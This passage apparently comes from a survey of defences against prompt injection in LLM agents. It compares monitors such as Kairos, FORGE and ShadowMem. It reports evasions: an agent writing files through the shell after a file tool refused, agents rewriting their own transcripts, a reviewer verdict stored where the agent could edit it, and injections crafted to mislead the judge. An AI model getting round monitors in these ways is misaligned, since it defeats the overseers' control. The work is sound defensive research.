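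Their threat model includes an agent that the attacker fully controls. They also ran 13 tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a fixed set of attacks. Below, "attacks" means the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal came about, and "tasks" means harmless tasks completed.

| Defence | 1.5B, attacks | 1.5B, tasks | 7B, attacks | 7B, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
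| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Marking of outside text, plus a detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Careful argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Only what the task requires | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |

Behind the strictest monitor, the two models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attempts, so the protection came from the gate. The smaller model completed more harmless tasks with this monitor, because it blocked the model's own unauthorised calls. With the larger model, the detector did better than any monitor, but these attackers did not adapt to the detector. The strictest monitor also had an advantage, because the researchers used its list of permitted actions to score the results.

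### Postponing the decision

Sometimes neither a rule nor a judge can determine at the time whether an action is harmful. Suppose an agent setting up a software project follows instructions to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version. Many projects have such scripts, but this one might steal a password.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, therefore let the monitor wait:

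1. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every file change and network request that leaves it passes through Kairos.
2. Kairos refuses anything that the operator's policy forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination.
3. It holds everything else. File changes go to a separate copy, and the agent gets a stand-in result for a delayed request, so it can continue working. If the agent needs the real reply to a request, the decision has to come first.
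4. Before a held action takes permanent effect, a decision maker reads the record and releases or discards it. This was GPT-4.1 in the tests, but it could be a person.

In the example, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the decision maker, which now has evidence against the script, discards it.

Kairos can contain even a fully hostile agent if the virtual machine has no other way out. But its decisions about what to release assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise where a value came from.

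On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos lowered the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would have held, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but completion fell to 42.7%. The security therefore came from the policy, while the later decisions let the agent complete more harmless tasks. Calls to the decision maker raised token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them.

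Holding actions causes more trouble in open-ended work, where later steps depend on earlier ones. In one test, agents under attack completed 37.1% of such tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. All these tests used simulated tools connected through an adapter, so they measured the policy and the decisions but not the virtual machine.

Kairos cannot stay entirely out of the agent's context. A stand-in result may describe something that never happens, and Kairos cannot erase it afterwards. So if the decision maker discards the action, Kairos sends a notice that lists what it withheld and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task. In the general design, this notice is the decision maker's justification. Fixed wording would be safer, because the decision maker reads hostile content.

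### An audit against Anderson's requirements

Li and colleagues graded eleven kinds of defence against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. The table shows five of them.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training a model to rank instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
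| Formal rules, as in FORGE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grades for hooks and FORGE seem generous, because both cover only the routes that somebody has connected to them. If an agent's script opens its own network connection, for example, FORGE may not intercept it. Experiments by Li and colleagues show that an agent can easily find another route. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a file tool that refuses to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the command line instead, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Kairos covers both routes but receives less information about each action, because a file path reveals less about an action's purpose than a named tool does.

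The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, ShadowMem's judge and Kairos's decision maker are all models that sit outside the agent but still read the data they judge. Li and colleagues fed the Claude Code and Codex reviewers broken or missing model replies, and all ten tests ended with the action blocked. But Codex stored its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent could write to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ShadowMem's isolation is only partial, because the agent's behaviour influences the notes. A separate memory also does not prevent failures caused by a false statement that misleads both the agent and the monitor.

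The records also need protection. With permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own session transcripts. When Li and colleagues added a forged entry in the right format and resumed the session, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all loaded it as a message from the user. Li and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a log of every tool call outside the agent, where software can add entries but not change existing ones. Every outside effect passes through Kairos, so it produces a similar record.

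### Harm within the rules

Fourteen attacks got past the strictest monitor in the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, all in the same task. The agent was allowed to write a status report about a pressure reading, and the attacker got it to write a false one. A rule can establish that the agent may write to the file, but not whether the report is true. The attacks that still took effect under FORGE on AgentDojo were similar, because the harm was in the agent's final answer, which the monitor did not check. Hempel and colleagues leave harm caused by the agent's answer out of their threat model.

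Kairos's decision maker can process meaning, but hostile text can mislead it. When attackers adapted their injections to the defence, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without Kairos. The successful ones targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the decision maker treated the document's instructions as the user's.

FORGE can enforce only rules that someone has written before the task starts. A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but it may omit or distort a condition, so people need to check the result. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised agent under an incomplete policy. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average worst harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a scale of 10.

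People can review cases that rules can't decide, but they get tired. In the same simulation, an attentive reviewer caught 90% of bad requests at first and fewer as requests accumulated. When no monitor screened requests before the reviewer saw them, a compromised agent that kept asking got a severe action approved in every episode. Automatically refusing every request after the first lowered this to 17.3% of episodes, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

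Review was more useful with the strictest monitor. A reviewer had to approve any permitted but consequential action the agent proposed after reading untrusted content. This reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and produced about one approval request for every two harmless tasks. All of these figures depend on an assumed reviewer. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the assumed starting rate of 90% looks optimistic.

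### Refusal codes and free-text reasons

An operating system reports a failed operation with a code from a fixed list, but coding agents usually receive a sentence. Li and colleagues warn that anyone who controls such text can influence what the agent does next, and they recommend typed errors that the harness handles before the model reads them.

As a middle course, an overseer could answer each blocked action with one of a dozen or so codes, each with an explanation that a person wrote in advance. MetaPermit's fixed feedback for each rule and the rule names in Claude Code are already close to this. The charity's agent might receive a code for personal data and a standard sentence about redaction. A free-text reason could point to the eleven entries in the appendix, which would save the agent a search, but it might also copy the phone numbers or a line from a tenant's letter into the context.

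| Reply to the agent | What the agent can use | Who can influence the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The fact that the action did not run | Nobody |
| Fixed code | The kind of problem | The people who wrote the list |
| Free-text reason | Details of the case | Possibly anyone whose text the overseer reads |

A refusal code still reveals some information to the agent. An overseer with 15 refusal codes can give 16 possible answers to a proposal, including approval, so each answer carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A hundred proposals could reveal up to 400 bits, so the overseer also needs to limit repeated attempts.

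Wang and colleagues tested whether attackers succeed more often when they can read the judge's reasons and the private notes. When a hostile user knew how ShadowMem worked but could observe only which actions ran, 12.5% of attacks succeeded. Letting the attacker's program read the reasons, or both the reasons and the notes, made no difference at first. With a stronger program, the rate rose to 16.7% with the reasons and 25.0% with both. In one successful attack, the attacker invented an innocent explanation for each fact in the notes, and nothing in the record could contradict these explanations. Wang and colleagues apparently did not test the stronger program without this feedback, so the program itself may account for some of the increase. When the attacker could write only in tool results, no attack succeeded, even with access to the reasons and notes, because the overseer could still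 compare each action with the user's genuine request.

Agents may need little more than a code to correct a mistake. In a drug-safety test, FORGE blocked 40 database queries because the agents had not yet registered for approval. The agents read the structured feedback, registered and tried again, and all 15 runs produced the right answer. The average cost of a run rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. LeanGuard's reasons were also brief, consisting of a rule and a hint, and they made recovery from a refusal somewhat more common.

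No experiment appears to have compared fixed codes with free-text reasons from the same gate. Until one does, an overseer could send the agent a fixed code and give the full reason only to the human operator, who can use it to investigate and correct a mistaken refusal.
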